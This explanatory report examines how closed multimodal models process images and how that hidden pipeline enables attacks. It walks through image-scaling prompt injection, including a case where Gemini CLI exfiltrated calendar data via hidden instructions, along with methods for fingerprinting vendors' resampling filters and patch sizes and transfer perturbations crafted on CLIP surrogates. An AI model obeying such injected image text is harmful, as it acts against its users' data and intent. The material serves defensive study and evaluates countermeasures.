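# Security risks of commercial multimodal AI models with closed vision pipelines

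## What is hidden when a model reads an image?

Multimodal models are AI models that take images as well as text and respond with text or actions, such as clicking a button. The best known are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. All three companies offer these models only as a service, so customers send a picture and a question over the internet and receive a reply, but never hold a copy of the model. A model offered this way is closed. Its vendor, the company that trains or serves it, does not publish its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) or its internal design. Many other organisations, called deployers, build products on closed models, from expense tools that read receipts to assistants that operate a web browser.

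The vision pipeline is a large part of what the deployer cannot inspect. It covers every step between an uploaded image and the language model: decoding, filtering, resizing, splitting into small squares and encoding those squares as numbers. Each step can alter or discard information. This matters for security because the images often come from strangers, and because researchers have known since 2013 that a small calculated change to an image, called an adversarial perturbation, can alter a neural network's output. Someone with white-box access to a model, meaning access to its weights and gradients, can compute how its output responds to a change in any pixel. A deployer has black-box access, which only allows them to send inputs and read outputs.

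### From upload to answer

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to fill in a form on a 4K monitor. The assistant's software takes a 3,840 by 2,160 pixel screenshot and sends it to the vendor, either inside the request, as a web address, or as a reference to a file already on the vendor's servers. The server decodes the file into a grid of pixels, and some information is already lost at this stage. Claude receives no metadata from an image and only the first frame of an animation, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide for developers. The customer has even less control over a PDF, because the server turns each page into an image at dimensions the customer does not choose.

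The provider may next apply an input filter, which stops certain images before the model answers. OpenAI tells developers that its system blocks CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, for safety reasons. It does not tell them what counts as a CAPTCHA, whether a separate classifier does the checking, or how often the filter blocks harmless images of distorted letters.

The pipeline then shrinks any image that exceeds the vendor's size limit. Vendors set these limits because larger images take more computation to process. Shrinking requires a resampling filter, a rule for turning many old pixels into one new pixel. The simplest filter keeps one pixel and drops its neighbours, while others take weighted averages over small or large neighbourhoods. Two filters can therefore produce images with the same dimensions but different content. An attacker can exploit this with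 a picture that shows something else once the pipeline has shrunk it.

The steps after resizing are easiest to follow in an open model such as Google's Gemma 3, where the numbers are public. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the full sequence. Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. A vision encoder, a neural network with about 417 million parameters (adjustable numbers) of its own, turns the patches into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The pipeline then averages neighbouring vectors until the grid measures 16 × 16, which leaves 256 visual tokens. Each visual token is one unit of image input and represents a square of 56 × 56 pixels.

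The language model takes vectors of a fixed length, the same length as those it uses for pieces of words, so a component called the projector has to convert these vectors first. In the notation of *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder maps an image I to a sequence of N vectors x₁ to x_N, and the projector maps each x into a vector z of the length that the language model uses. The language model then processes the z vectors together with the user's words and generates its answer one token at a time. It has no access to the original file, so if a line of small print vanished in the resizing, or two letters merged inside one patch, it can only guess what the text was.

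The model's answer to the office worker may be a position on the screen. The hidden resizing then has a visible effect, because Claude returns coordinates for the shrunken image, and software that applies them directly to the full screen clicks in the wrong place.

### Models without a separate encoder

The three-part design of encoder, projector and language model is common but not universal. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) describes two early models, Fuyu and EVE, that fed image patches straight into the language model, and a later one, NEO, that narrowed the quality gap with models that have an encoder. Google has since adopted the approach for an open model. According to Google's *Gemma 4 12B the developer guide*, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no vision encoder, while other models in the family have encoders of 150 million or 550 million parameters. Google's stated reason,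 in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, is that separate encoders add delay and take up memory.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained two matched series of eleven language models, one with a pretrained encoder and one that received image patches through a simple projection. In the second series, the first layers of the language model took over the encoder's work. They transformed visual tokens much earlier than in the models with an encoder, but treated text almost identically. For a while during training, the language model made little use of the image. Then the share of attention that one middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter model gave to visual tokens rose abruptly from 0.217 to 0.645.

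Models without a vision encoder did worse on images than models with one at every scale that Chen and colleagues measured, but they improved faster with more computing power. By extrapolation, the researchers expect these models to catch up at roughly 10²² arithmetic operations of training, about a thousandth of what recent flagship models use. They expect performance on screenshots and printed text, which deployers care about most, to catch up considerably later than performance on diagrams and charts. Even so, the design is a realistic option for any large vendor. A closed model may therefore have no vision encoder to identify, and the vendors' image documentation does not establish whether Claude, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 has one.

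### One screenshot, three vendors

The vendors publish a fair amount about the stages before the encoder. Their current rules show what happens to the 3,840 × 2,160 screenshot.

Anthropic cuts images into patches of 28 × 28 pixels and counts each patch as one visual token. Its standard tier allows at most 1,568 pixels on the long edge and 1,568 visual tokens, while its high-resolution tier, for Claude 4.7 and later models, allows 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens. An image must meet both limits, so on the standard tier the system shrinks a large 16:9 screenshot to 1,456 × 819 pixels. That takes 52 columns and 30 rows of patches (29.25 rounded up), or 1,560 tokens. One more pixel of width would require another column and exceed the token limit. At the full 1,568 pixels of width, the screenshot would be 882 pixels high and take 56 × 32 patches, or 1,792 tokens. After resizing, the pipeline pads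 the bottom edge to fill the last row of patches, as Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains. On the high-resolution tier, the largest permitted size for the same screenshot is 2,576 × 1,449 pixels, which takes 92 × 52 patches and uses all 4,784 tokens.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI divides images into patches of 32 × 32 pixels and lets the developer choose a level of detail. At "original", the screenshot keeps its size because it is far below the limits of 65,535 pixels per side and 30,000 patches, and it takes up 120 × 68 = 8,160 patches. At "high", the limit is 2,500 patches, so the screenshot is shrunk to about 2,104 × 1,184 pixels, or 66 × 37 = 2,442 patches. OpenAI then multiplies the number of patches by 1.2 to get the number of billed tokens, which is 9,792 at "original" and 2,931 at "high". It does not explain this factor, which was much higher for some older models (2.46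 for one version of GPT-4.1 nano). The number of billed tokens is therefore a poor guide to how finely an OpenAI model samples an image.

The calculation cannot go as far for Gemini 4, because Google's *Media resolution* page gives neither a patch size nor the dimensions after resizing. It lists an approximate number of tokens for each level a developer can choose: 280 at "low", 560 at "medium", 1,120 at "high" or by default, and 2,240 at "ultra_high", which Google recommends for operating a computer. Dividing the screenshot's pixels by 1,120 gives a square of about 86 × 86 pixels per token. This figure is a poor guide to lost detail, because a pipeline like Gemma 3's processes much smaller patches first and merges them afterwards.

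The last column below shows what happens to a letter that was 20 pixels tall on the monitor.

| Model and setting | Size after resizing | Patches | Tokens | 20-pixel letter becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard tier | 1,456 × 819 | 52 × 30 = 1,560 | 1,560 | 7.6 pixels |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 2,576 × 1,449 | 92 × 52 = 4,784 | 4,784 | 13.4 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 2,104 × 1,184 | 66 × 37 = 2,442 | 2,931 (billed) | 11 pixels |
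| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 3,840 × 2,160 | 120 × 68 = 8,160 | 9,792 (billed) | 20 pixels |
| Gemini 4, default | not published | not published | about 1,120 | unknown |
| Gemini 4, "ultra_high" | not published | not published | about 2,240 | unknown |

On the standard Claude tier, the model works with about a seventh of the original pixels. A warning in small type that a person reads easily may be nearly illegible to the model, and by default neither the person nor the model is told that the image was resized. Developers can request an error instead, and Anthropic rejects oversized screenshots returned through its computer-use and browser-use tools.

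A change of model can alter these numbers even if the deployer's code stays the same. A developer who leaves OpenAI's detail setting blank gets "auto", which means "high" on GPT-5.4 and "original" on GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.4 shrinks the screenshot to 2,048 × 1,152 pixels, or 2,304 patches, while the same request to GPT-6 Astra yields 8,160 patches. GPT-5.1 instead reduces the screenshot to 1,365 × 768 pixels and covers it with six tiles of 512 × 512 pixels, for which OpenAI bills 910 tokens. A deployer's security tests on one of these models therefore use different pixels from those the next model receives.

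### What the documentation leaves out

All three vendors' developer documentation on image input has the same gaps, though Google's are wider. The table does not cover system cards, which are vendors' reports on a model's tests, limits and safeguards.

| | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Google (Gemini 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File types and request limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patch size | 28 × 28 pixels | 32 × 32 pixels | No |
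| Token counts | Exact formula | Formula, with an unexplained multiplier | Approximate counts for each level |
| Size after resizing | Exact rule, with code | Rules that allow a calculation | No |
| Resampling filter | No | No | No |
| Encoder design and weights | No | No | No |
| Image training data | No | No | No |
| Input classifiers | Explicit images excluded, method not described | CAPTCHAs blocked, method not described | Refusals under safety policies, method not described |
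| Training against manipulated images | No | No | No |

Vendors disclose the image-processing details that their customers need. Customers pay by the token, so they need to predict token counts, and products that click on things need to convert coordinates. Anthropic therefore supplies code that computes the resized dimensions to the pixel. The code leaves the developer to do the resizing with an ordinary image library, and Anthropic does not name the resampling filter that its own servers use. The filter does not affect billing or coordinates, but it is critical to an attack that depends on what remains visible after the image is shrunk.

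The entries on input classifiers are partial for a similar reason. All three companies say their systems will not respond to some images, but none explains in this documentation whether a separate program blocks those images or the model itself is trained to decline. The difference matters to deployers because a company can change a separate filter without changing the model's name.

Google discloses more about its open Gemma models than about Gemini. It publishes Gemma's encoder sizes, and its *Vision understanding* guide gives the input resolutions. Most Gemma 3 models use 896 × 896 pixels, while Gemma 4 offers a choice of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens, which determines how far the image shrinks. Three of those token budgets are also listed for Gemini 4. The two families may share methods, but Google does not confirm this, so anyone who tests Gemma as a stand-in for Gemini is relying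 on a guess.

### The same model on two platforms

Even a complete description of a model would not tell a deployer everything, because vendors sell the same model through several channels, and image handling can differ between them. Claude is available directly from Anthropic and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock, the size limit for an image is 5 megabytes instead of 10, and customers must embed the image in the request rather than send a web address. Anthropic documents those differences, but Google's customers had to discover a larger one themselves.

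Google offers Gemini through the Gemini API, aimed at individual developers, and through its business cloud platform, long called Vertex AI. In *Significant Image Token Count Discrepancy between Vertex AI and Gemini API backends*, a user called dev7608 reported sending the same 700 × 1,003 pixel image to Gemini 2.5 Flash through both. Vertex AI counted 1,806 image tokens and the Gemini API counted 258. The report is issue 1907 in the public repository for Google's Python software kit. It is labeled "bug", with a priority that means a fix may have to wait beyond the next release. As of 10 January 2026, the issue showed no reply from Google and no fix.

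The two figures differ by a factor of exactly seven, which suggests that Vertex AI cut the picture into pieces and the Gemini API treated it as one. Google's documentation for each platform fits the other platform's result better. Its guide for the Gemini API, Google's *Image understanding*, states that an image counts as 258 tokens if neither side exceeds 384 pixels and that the system splits larger images into tiles of 258 tokens each. By that rule, the Gemini API should have counted several tiles. The current page of the same name for the business platform, Google's *Image understanding*, gives a flat 258 tokens per image for models before Gemini 3, yet dev7608 measured 1,806 there.

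Google also offers a rough formula for the number of tiles, but it doesn't match every reported token count, even with one reduced view of the whole picture added. For this image the formula gives six tiles, and the additional view would make seven. For an image of 1,250 × 356 pixels, the same calculation predicts thirteen units of 258 tokens, but Hoang_Dinh_Thanh, in *Mismatch image token count. 11x difference?*, reported 2,838 tokens, or eleven units, for an earlier Gemini model.

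The token counts in issue 1907 differed between the two platforms, most likely because the services prepared the image differently. An accounting error can also produce a gap. In *Token counts mismatch*, fat_panda complained of a ninefold gap on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and support staff on Google's forum acknowledged that the tool for counting tokens in advance was wrong and that the usage record attached to each answer was right. That explanation does not fit issue 1907, where the advance count and the usage record agreed on each platform. Proving that the services prepared the image differently would require testing what the model could read through each one, for example with a line of very small print, and dev7608 did not report such a test.

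A second complaint shows that, from outside the service, a fault in the pipeline can look like a fault in the customer's own code. In *Inconsistent Probability Scores Between GCS URI and Image Bytes Input*, harrylawson37 describes sending what should have been the same image to a customised Gemini model in two ways, as raw data and as an address in Google's cloud storage. The model gave the same answer both times, but with a confidence of 0.9999 for the raw data and 0.8365 for the address. The user blamed separate processing paths inside the service, but the published code suggests a more ordinary cause. It passes the address as a plain string, whereas Google's sample code wraps an address in an object that marks it as an image. The model may have received only the text of the address, without the image.

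Gemini 3 uses a new method to convert images into tokens, and Google now lists the same token counts for it on both platforms. The tile arithmetic therefore applies to older models. A deployer that tests a model through one channel and runs its product on another still cannot assume the test results apply to the product, unless it has checked that both channels process images the same way.

### Why vendors keep the pipeline closed

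Vendors give reasons for keeping models secret as a whole, but rarely defend the secrecy of image processing in particular. When OpenAI published a technical report in March 2023 on GPT-4, a model that accepted images, it withheld the model's architecture, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Secrecy helps a vendor compete because a good vision system is expensive to develop, and a rival that knew how it was built could avoid much of that cost.

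Copying is a related and realistic worry for vendors. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that ordinary queries costing less than 20 dollars could recover the final layer of two older OpenAI text models. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. A vendor whose public interface has leaked part of a model has reason to disclose as little as possible about the rest.

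The argument for secrecy most relevant to security is that disclosure enables misuse. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute a misleading image directly, instead of having to craft it on another model and hope it also works on the target. Publishing how a CAPTCHA filter works would likewise help people get past it.

This conflicts with one of the oldest rules in security. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures everything except the key. The US standards agency NIST likewise advises that a computer system's security should not depend on hiding how it is built. Designs leak through staff, theft or patient experiment, and the owner may not find out. A leaked key is easy to replace, but replacing a vision encoder means retraining at least part of the model, and every customer depends on the leaked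 encoder in the meantime.

Kerckhoffs's rule allows a vendor to use secrecy to make attacks harder, provided its defences would hold without it. This is a sound argument for keeping model weights secret, because they give an attacker the most help and are hard to reconstruct through the interface. The argument is much weaker for the resampling filter, because image libraries offer only a handful of common filters and an attacker can send test patterns and see which ones the model reports. It is also hard to see the commercial value of keeping the filter secret, at least for a vendor such as Anthropic that already publishes the exact dimensions of the resized image. A deployer that wants to show its staff the same resized image the model receives has to run the same tests or do without. Whether the law requires vendors to disclose more is a separate question.

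## How can the model see a different picture from the user?

Multimodal models can read text in images and sometimes follow it as an instruction. If a photograph contains an instruction to ignore the picture and give a particular reply, the model may comply, even though the user who uploaded the photograph asked for something else. This is called visual prompt injection. It works because the model cannot reliably distinguish the user's request from instructions in the image.

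Larger models can be easier to attack with text placed in an image. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested several models by showing them a picture of a tiger and asking what was in it. Some versions of the picture contained text telling the model not to describe the image. Every model could read the text, but only the larger ones, including Llava-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4o, followed it correctly. The smaller models apparently resisted only because they were worse at following instructions.

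If an attacker writes an instruction visibly in an image, the user may notice it. An image-scaling attack avoids this by using an image that shows different content once the pipeline shrinks it. The user sees nothing wrong in the full-size image, but the model receives a smaller version that contains the instruction.

### Eight pixels shrunk to two

For example, a pipeline might have to shrink a row of eight light grey pixels to two. Each pixel has a brightness of 200 on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The simplest filter, nearest neighbour, keeps one pixel from each group of four, say the third and the seventh, and discards the other six. An attacker who knows this can paint those two pixels black and leave the rest unchanged.

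| | The row the user sees | Shrunk by keeping pixels 3 and 7 | Shrunk by averaging each four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 200 200 200 200 200 200 200 | 200 200 | 200 200 |
| Pixels 3 and 7 painted black | 200 200 **0** 200 200 200 **0** 200 | 0 0 | 150 150 |
| All pixels painted black | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| Pixel 1 lightened, pixel 2 darkened | **240 160** 200 200 200 200 200 200 | 200 200 | 200 200 |

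In the second line, the user sees a light row with two dark specks and the model receives solid black. The effect is stronger in a real picture, which shrinks in both directions. At a ratio of four, nearest neighbour uses one pixel in sixteen, and at a ratio of ten, one in a hundred. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein et al., 2020) identifies this use of so few pixels as the root cause of image-scaling attacks. It shows that if a filter reads σ pixels in each direction and the image shrinks by a factor β, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most (σ/β)². The attacker cannot change σ but can raise β by starting with a larger image.

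Averaging removes most of this opportunity because every pixel counts equally. The two black pixels now produce a slightly darker grey, and an attacker could get a black result only by blackening the whole row, which the user would see. Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks against averaging. Both always got the hidden picture into the small image, but parts of it were visible at full size in every case. One attack also typically had to change about half of the pixels.

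In the last line of the table, the user can see that two pixels have changed, but the changes cancel out when averaged and the model receives the original row. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) used the same principle to make pairs of images that have opposite correct answers to a question but are identical, bit for bit, after preprocessing. Of the 20 preprocessing configurations they examined, 17 allowed such pairs, and they proved that their method could not produce any for the other three. An averaging filter also allowed them, so a filter that keeps hidden text out of the small image can still drop something the user sees plainly. Building such a pair requires knowing the exact arithmetic of the resizing step, which vendors of closed models do not publish.

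### Attacks on older classifiers

The first targets were image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) described the attack in full, two years after a first short paper. Its method also caused obvious errors in cloud image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, although these companies hid both the scaling algorithm and the size to which they scaled images.

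Classifiers were convenient targets because most accepted only small images of a fixed size, often 224 × 224 or 299 × 299 pixels, so an ordinary photograph shrank by a large factor. The attacker also didn't need to know anything about the classifier itself, because a good classifier will report a dog if the small image clearly shows one, whatever the large image shows.

The same trick can corrupt a model during training. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) hid a small black square in training pictures so that it appeared only after the pictures were shrunk. The classifier learned to associate the square with a category the attacker chose. With 5% of the training images altered, the attack worked almost every time, and someone quickly checking the full-size pictures would probably have missed the changes.

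Whether an attack stayed hidden depended heavily on the software library used to shrink the image. Quiring and colleagues found that OpenCV and TensorFlow calculated each new pixel from a fixed number of original pixels, however large the original image was. Nearest neighbour scaling used one pixel, bilinear used two in each direction, and bicubic used four in each direction. In Pillow, a common image library for Python, the bilinear and bicubic filters read more pixels as the original got larger. In a study of 36 people, participants missed most of the hidden pictures made for OpenCV and TensorFlow once the image shrank by more than a factor of five, but they always spotted those made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic filters.

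Most libraries already offered the fix as an option called antialiasing, which makes the filter use many more of the original pixels. In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) tested it on 1,000 photographs, each concealing another. The table gives the share of photographs that the Inception classifier named correctly after TensorFlow resized them.

| Photographs | Antialiasing | Visible picture named | Hidden picture named |
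|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Off | 86.9% | 0.2% |
| Attacked | Off | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| Clean | On | 85.0% | 0.2% |
| Attacked | On | 82.1% | 0.3% |

Antialiasing reduced the attack's success to chance level but lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points, probably because it blurs them slightly. It can also make resizing large images far slower, and TensorFlow and OpenCV left it off by default. The attack also worked poorly at a different input size. A second classifier, which worked at 224 × 224 pixels instead of the 299 × 299 the attack was designed for, almost never recognised the hidden picture, though its accuracy on the visible one fell from 71% to 34%.

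Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers behind the root-cause analysis, said in a 2020 press release from TU Braunschweig that nobody had reported a real attack so far. But *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) found that most scaling defences failed when an attack combined weaknesses in the scaling step with weaknesses in the classifier. Such an attack does not need to hide a whole second picture, because a small change can be enough to mislead the classifier.

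### Trail of Bits and the calendar

The hidden picture can be a sentence that a multimodal model may act on. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, released by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes successful attacks on several products. Most ran on Google's Gemini: Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant; Vertex AI Studio, the web console of Google's business platform; Gemini's web interface; and the Gemini API, which the researchers reached through a command-line program called llm. The attacks also worked on Google Assistant on an Android phone and on Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

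The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI. The researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that lets one program operate others. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving models access to outside tools. A user uploaded a harmless-looking image. Gemini CLI displayed no preview, so the user could not see that shrinking the image had turned part of it into readable instructions. The model followed them, and Zapier sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

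Gemini CLI ran every tool call without asking the user, because the default configuration for Zapier's server marked it as trusted. This setting mattered at least as much as the image. The scaling trick kept the user from noticing the instruction, but a confirmation request would have given them a chance to catch the attack before the program emailed calendar entries to a stranger. With automatic approval, even a visible instruction could have done the same damage if the user had not looked closely at the picture.

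Trail of Bits showed that the attack was possible on these products in mid-2025, but its post doesn't include success rates, the number of attempts or image sizes, so readers can't tell how reliably the attack worked. The company says the problem is widespread well beyond the products it names, but it reports no scaling attack on an OpenAI or Anthropic product.

### How outsiders identify the hidden filter

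An attack image made for one filter may fail on another, so Trail of Bits first had to find out how each product resized images. They sent test pictures with checkerboards, concentric circles, horizontal and vertical bands, slanted edges and moiré patterns (fine lines that interfere with one another). Each filter distorts these pictures differently. For example, a very fine checkerboard blends into even grey if the filter averages pixels, but can turn into coarse false stripes if it samples them. Bicubic filters tend to leave faint halos beside sharp edges. The researchers could usually use the blurring, halos, false patterns and colour errors to identify both the algorithm and the library that implemented it. The library matters because two versions of "bicubic" can align pixels differently or differ in antialiasing.

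The company then tailored an image to each filter. A bicubic filter with no antialiasing calculates each new pixel from sixteen original ones and gives some of them much more weight than others, so an attacker can control the result by changing only those few. In the published example, shrinking the picture turned its dark areas red, which made black letters stand out against them. Trail of Bits also released a free program, Anamorpher, that produces such images for the three most common filters, so an attacker no longer needs to work out the mathematics.

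A later method recovers other parts of the pipeline by asking a model to count. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) showed models a grid of coloured squares and asked how many squares it had per side. A model often miscounts when the edges of the squares line up with the boundaries between its patches, because no patch then contains an edge. As the squares grow, accuracy drops at regular intervals, and researchers can work out the patch size from the spacing of these drops.

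For Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5, accuracy dropped at multiples of 14 pixels. This would fit Anthropic's 28-pixel visual tokens if the pipeline merges 14-pixel patches two by two. GPT-4o showed no pattern until Hu and colleagues placed the grid on a larger black canvas. They concluded from the intervals that then appeared, and from a further consistency test, that the model shrank every picture to 512 × 512 pixels and used 16-pixel patches. They estimate that a basic run costs 10 to 50 dollars in API fees, so keeping the resizing rules secret adds a modest expense for a determined attacker.

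### Chameleon and attacks that learn from replies

Trail of Bits used static images, each built for a known filter. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) proposes an attack that adapts to the model's replies. A program sends an image to the model, scores the reply, changes the pixels slightly and tries again, up to 50 times. The abstract reports that the attack succeeded 84.5% of the time, against 32.1% for static attacks, and reduced the accuracy of decisions in multi-step tasks by more than 45%.

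These figures deserve little weight. None of them appears in the paper's results, which report 87 successes in 100 trials for one search method and 91 in 100 for another. Zeeshan and Satti do not describe the static attacks behind the 32.1% figure, so readers can't judge whether the comparison was fair. They tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 20 images and tested no defence.

*Chameleon* also has deeper problems with what it measured, which make it weak evidence of how well an adaptive scaling attack works, though such an attack is plausible. The search starts from random noise, and the paper does not explain how a readable instruction gets into the picture. Its "decision manipulation rate", which counts any unintended classification or response, is identical to its success rate, so a confused answer may have counted as a successful injection. The paper also compares three resampling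 filters, but a customer cannot choose the filter on Google's servers, so at least some of the shrinking presumably happened on the researchers' own computer. The reported averages of 23 and 32 rounds per success are inconsistent with the reported 12 and 16 calls to the model per trial, since each round needs at least one reply.

### Hidden text that survives averaging

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) shows that shrinking a picture with an averaging filter does not stop every kind of hidden text. Zhao, Ji and colleagues used an image generator to work sentences into busy textures such as foliage or woven fabric. The letters are broad light and dark areas beneath fine detail. Shrinking the picture removes the detail and leaves the letters, as squinting would, and an averaging filter does this as well as any other.

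The researchers made 300 such images, fixed them in advance and showed them to four closed models at two sizes. An image counted as a success if the model did not report the hidden text at 512 × 512 pixels but did at 64 × 64. The attack succeeded on 60% of images for GPT-4o, 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 63% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 54% for Gemini 3 Flash. The test favoured the attack because the question explicitly asked what text the model could see. It also did not establish that people would overlook the text in the larger version.

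The attack's average success rate fell as images got larger, from 59% at 64 × 64 pixels to 18% at 128 × 128 and under 6% at 336 × 336. Current vendor limits are far above 336 × 336, so this attack matters mainly for products that send the model tiny thumbnails. When Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages that an AI agent was browsing, Gemini 3 Flash detected the hidden instruction in 68% of cases, up from 37% in the baseline, but took a harmful action in only 4%, up from 2.3%. Results for GPT-4o were similar, with harmful actions in 3.7% of cases.

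### How good are the fixes?

The easiest fix for the basic attack is safer resampling, using either an averaging filter or one that widens with the size of the image. The vendor can apply it without involving customers. It adds some blur and processing time, but the extra processing is small compared with running a large model. However, a customer cannot confirm from the documentation that a vendor has made the change. Trail of Bits advises against relying on the choice of filter at all, because attacks are not limited to the three common filters. The results of Zhao and colleagues support that caution, since averaging reduced the success rate only from 68% to 67% on a separate set of 100 images tested on an open model.

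Rejecting oversized images, as Trail of Bits recommends, prevents shrinking from revealing hidden text. Anthropic offers this as an option. Developers can mark an image so that the service returns an error instead of resizing it, and the error message gives the largest size that would fit. The service also rejects images whose dimensions it cannot determine. Anthropic presents the option as a way to keep click coordinates accurate and does not mention that it also guards against hidden text.

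The option is off by default, and the developer must set it for every image. It does not cover PDFs, so a cautious deployer would convert the pages to images and set the option for each one. Without the option, large images can shrink enough to leave considerable room for an attack. Anthropic accepts images of up to 8,000 × 8,000 pixels. Under its published rules, an image of that size shrinks by a factor of 7.3 per side on the standard tier, to 1,092 × 1,092, and by about 4.1 on the high-resolution tier. People in the 2020 study missed most attacks above a factor of five, but only with the vulnerable filters, and Anthropic has not disclosed which filter it uses.

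A refusal also leaves the deployer to resize the picture. If the deployer shrinks it with a poorly chosen filter, the hidden text appears at that step, before the picture reaches the model. Anthropic suggests Pillow in its sample code and leaves the filter at the library's default. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues reported that Pillow 6.0 defaulted to nearest neighbour, the easiest filter to attack. Later versions default to bicubic, which in Pillow uses all the pixels, but a deployer is safer naming the filter because the default can change.

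Showing the user the processed image addresses the mismatch directly. Trail of Bits recommends a preview whenever a system transforms an image, including in command-line and API tools. The preview has to come from the same resizing step that feeds the model, since a thumbnail made by the web browser may use a different filter and look harmless. A preview would probably have exposed the instruction in the calendar attack, but it doesn't help when nobody looks at the images, as when a company processes ten thousand receipts overnight.

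Software can make the comparison for such automated uses. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, detected 99% to 100% of attacks that replaced the whole picture, either by looking for the regular pattern that altered pixels leave or by comparing pixels directly. When the attack changed only a small area, which is closer to hiding a sentence, the best method detected 90%. That method failed against attackers who knew about it, but comparing pixels directly worked better against them.

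Zhao and colleagues built a detector that compares the text in the full image with the text in nine smaller versions, and rejects the image if words appear consistently in only the smaller versions. It cut the success rate of their attack from 61% to 24%. After one round in which the attackers trained against the detector, it still cut the rate from 43% to 15%. It rejected none of the 110 clean images in the two tests, but that is too few to show how often a busy service would reject harmless ones. Reading every image ten times also takes a lot of computation.

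These measures deal only with text that appears when an image is shrunk, so they do not stop a model from obeying text that was legible in the original. Trail of Bits therefore considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive action.

### Which products show what the model receives?

No current product from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google appears to show users the processed image. The best direct evidence is from August 2025, when Trail of Bits found that Gemini CLI had no preview and that Vertex AI Studio displayed the original high-resolution picture while the model worked from a smaller version. Showing the original is arguably worse than showing nothing, because users will assume that the model's answer is about the picture they see beside it. Google may have changed either product since.

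Developers can get closer to the model's view than ordinary users can. With Claude, a developer who resizes an image to fit the model's size limits before sending it has the same picture the model processes, apart from blank padding at the edges, and can show it to the user. Agents that operate a computer or browser through Anthropic's own tools already have to work this way. With GPT-6 Astra, the "original" setting leaves most pictures at full size, so the uploaded file is usually close to what the model receives. Gemini 4 offers no equivalent because Google does not publish the dimensions of resized images.

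## Why do images crafted on open models mislead closed ones?

An image-scaling attack depends on what appears when the pipeline shrinks a picture, whereas in a transfer attack, the attacker spreads a faint adversarial perturbation across the whole picture so that the model describes something the user doesn't see. In an example from *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the original picture shows a motorboat, but GPT-5.4 describes the perturbed version as three sheep peeking out of a trailer.

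An attacker without white-box access to the closed model calculates the perturbation on a surrogate, an open model that anyone can download, and sends the finished image to the closed one. It is surprising that this works, because the closed model may have a different vision encoder, training data and language model.

The usual surrogates are versions of CLIP, a family of vision encoders that OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP was trained on images paired with captions, which moved the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. As a result, two pictures with similar content get similar vectors even if few of their pixels match, and an attacker who can shift a picture's vector can change what the picture appears to show to the model.

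The attack makes the model misperceive an image without changing the rules it follows. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, point out that the model answers honestly based on what it misperceives, so training it to refuse harmful requests doesn't help. They also note that images that cause misrecognition work consistently across models, while images designed to override a model's rules do so unreliably.

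### The objective

The attacker chooses a source image x, which the user will see, and a target image t, which shows what the model should report. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, give the general problem. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

D₁(f₁(x + δ), f₁(t)) + … + D_M(f_M(x + δ), f_M(t)), where no value in δ exceeds ε.

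Here f₁ to f_M are the surrogate encoders, each D measures the distance between two vectors, and ε is the perturbation budget. The sum is small only if every encoder maps the altered picture to a vector close to the target's.

The distance is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. To calculate the similarity, one multiplies the matching entries, adds the products and divides the sum by both lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. The same arithmetic applies to an encoder's vectors, which have hundreds of entries.

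Most of these studies use a budget of 16/255. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as values from 0 to 255, and researchers write the budget as a fraction because models usually rescale those values to between 0 and 1. Under this budget, an attacker can change each value by up to 16, or about 6% of the full range, so a value of 200 can become anything from 184 to 216. Nie and colleagues' images changed each value by about nine on average.

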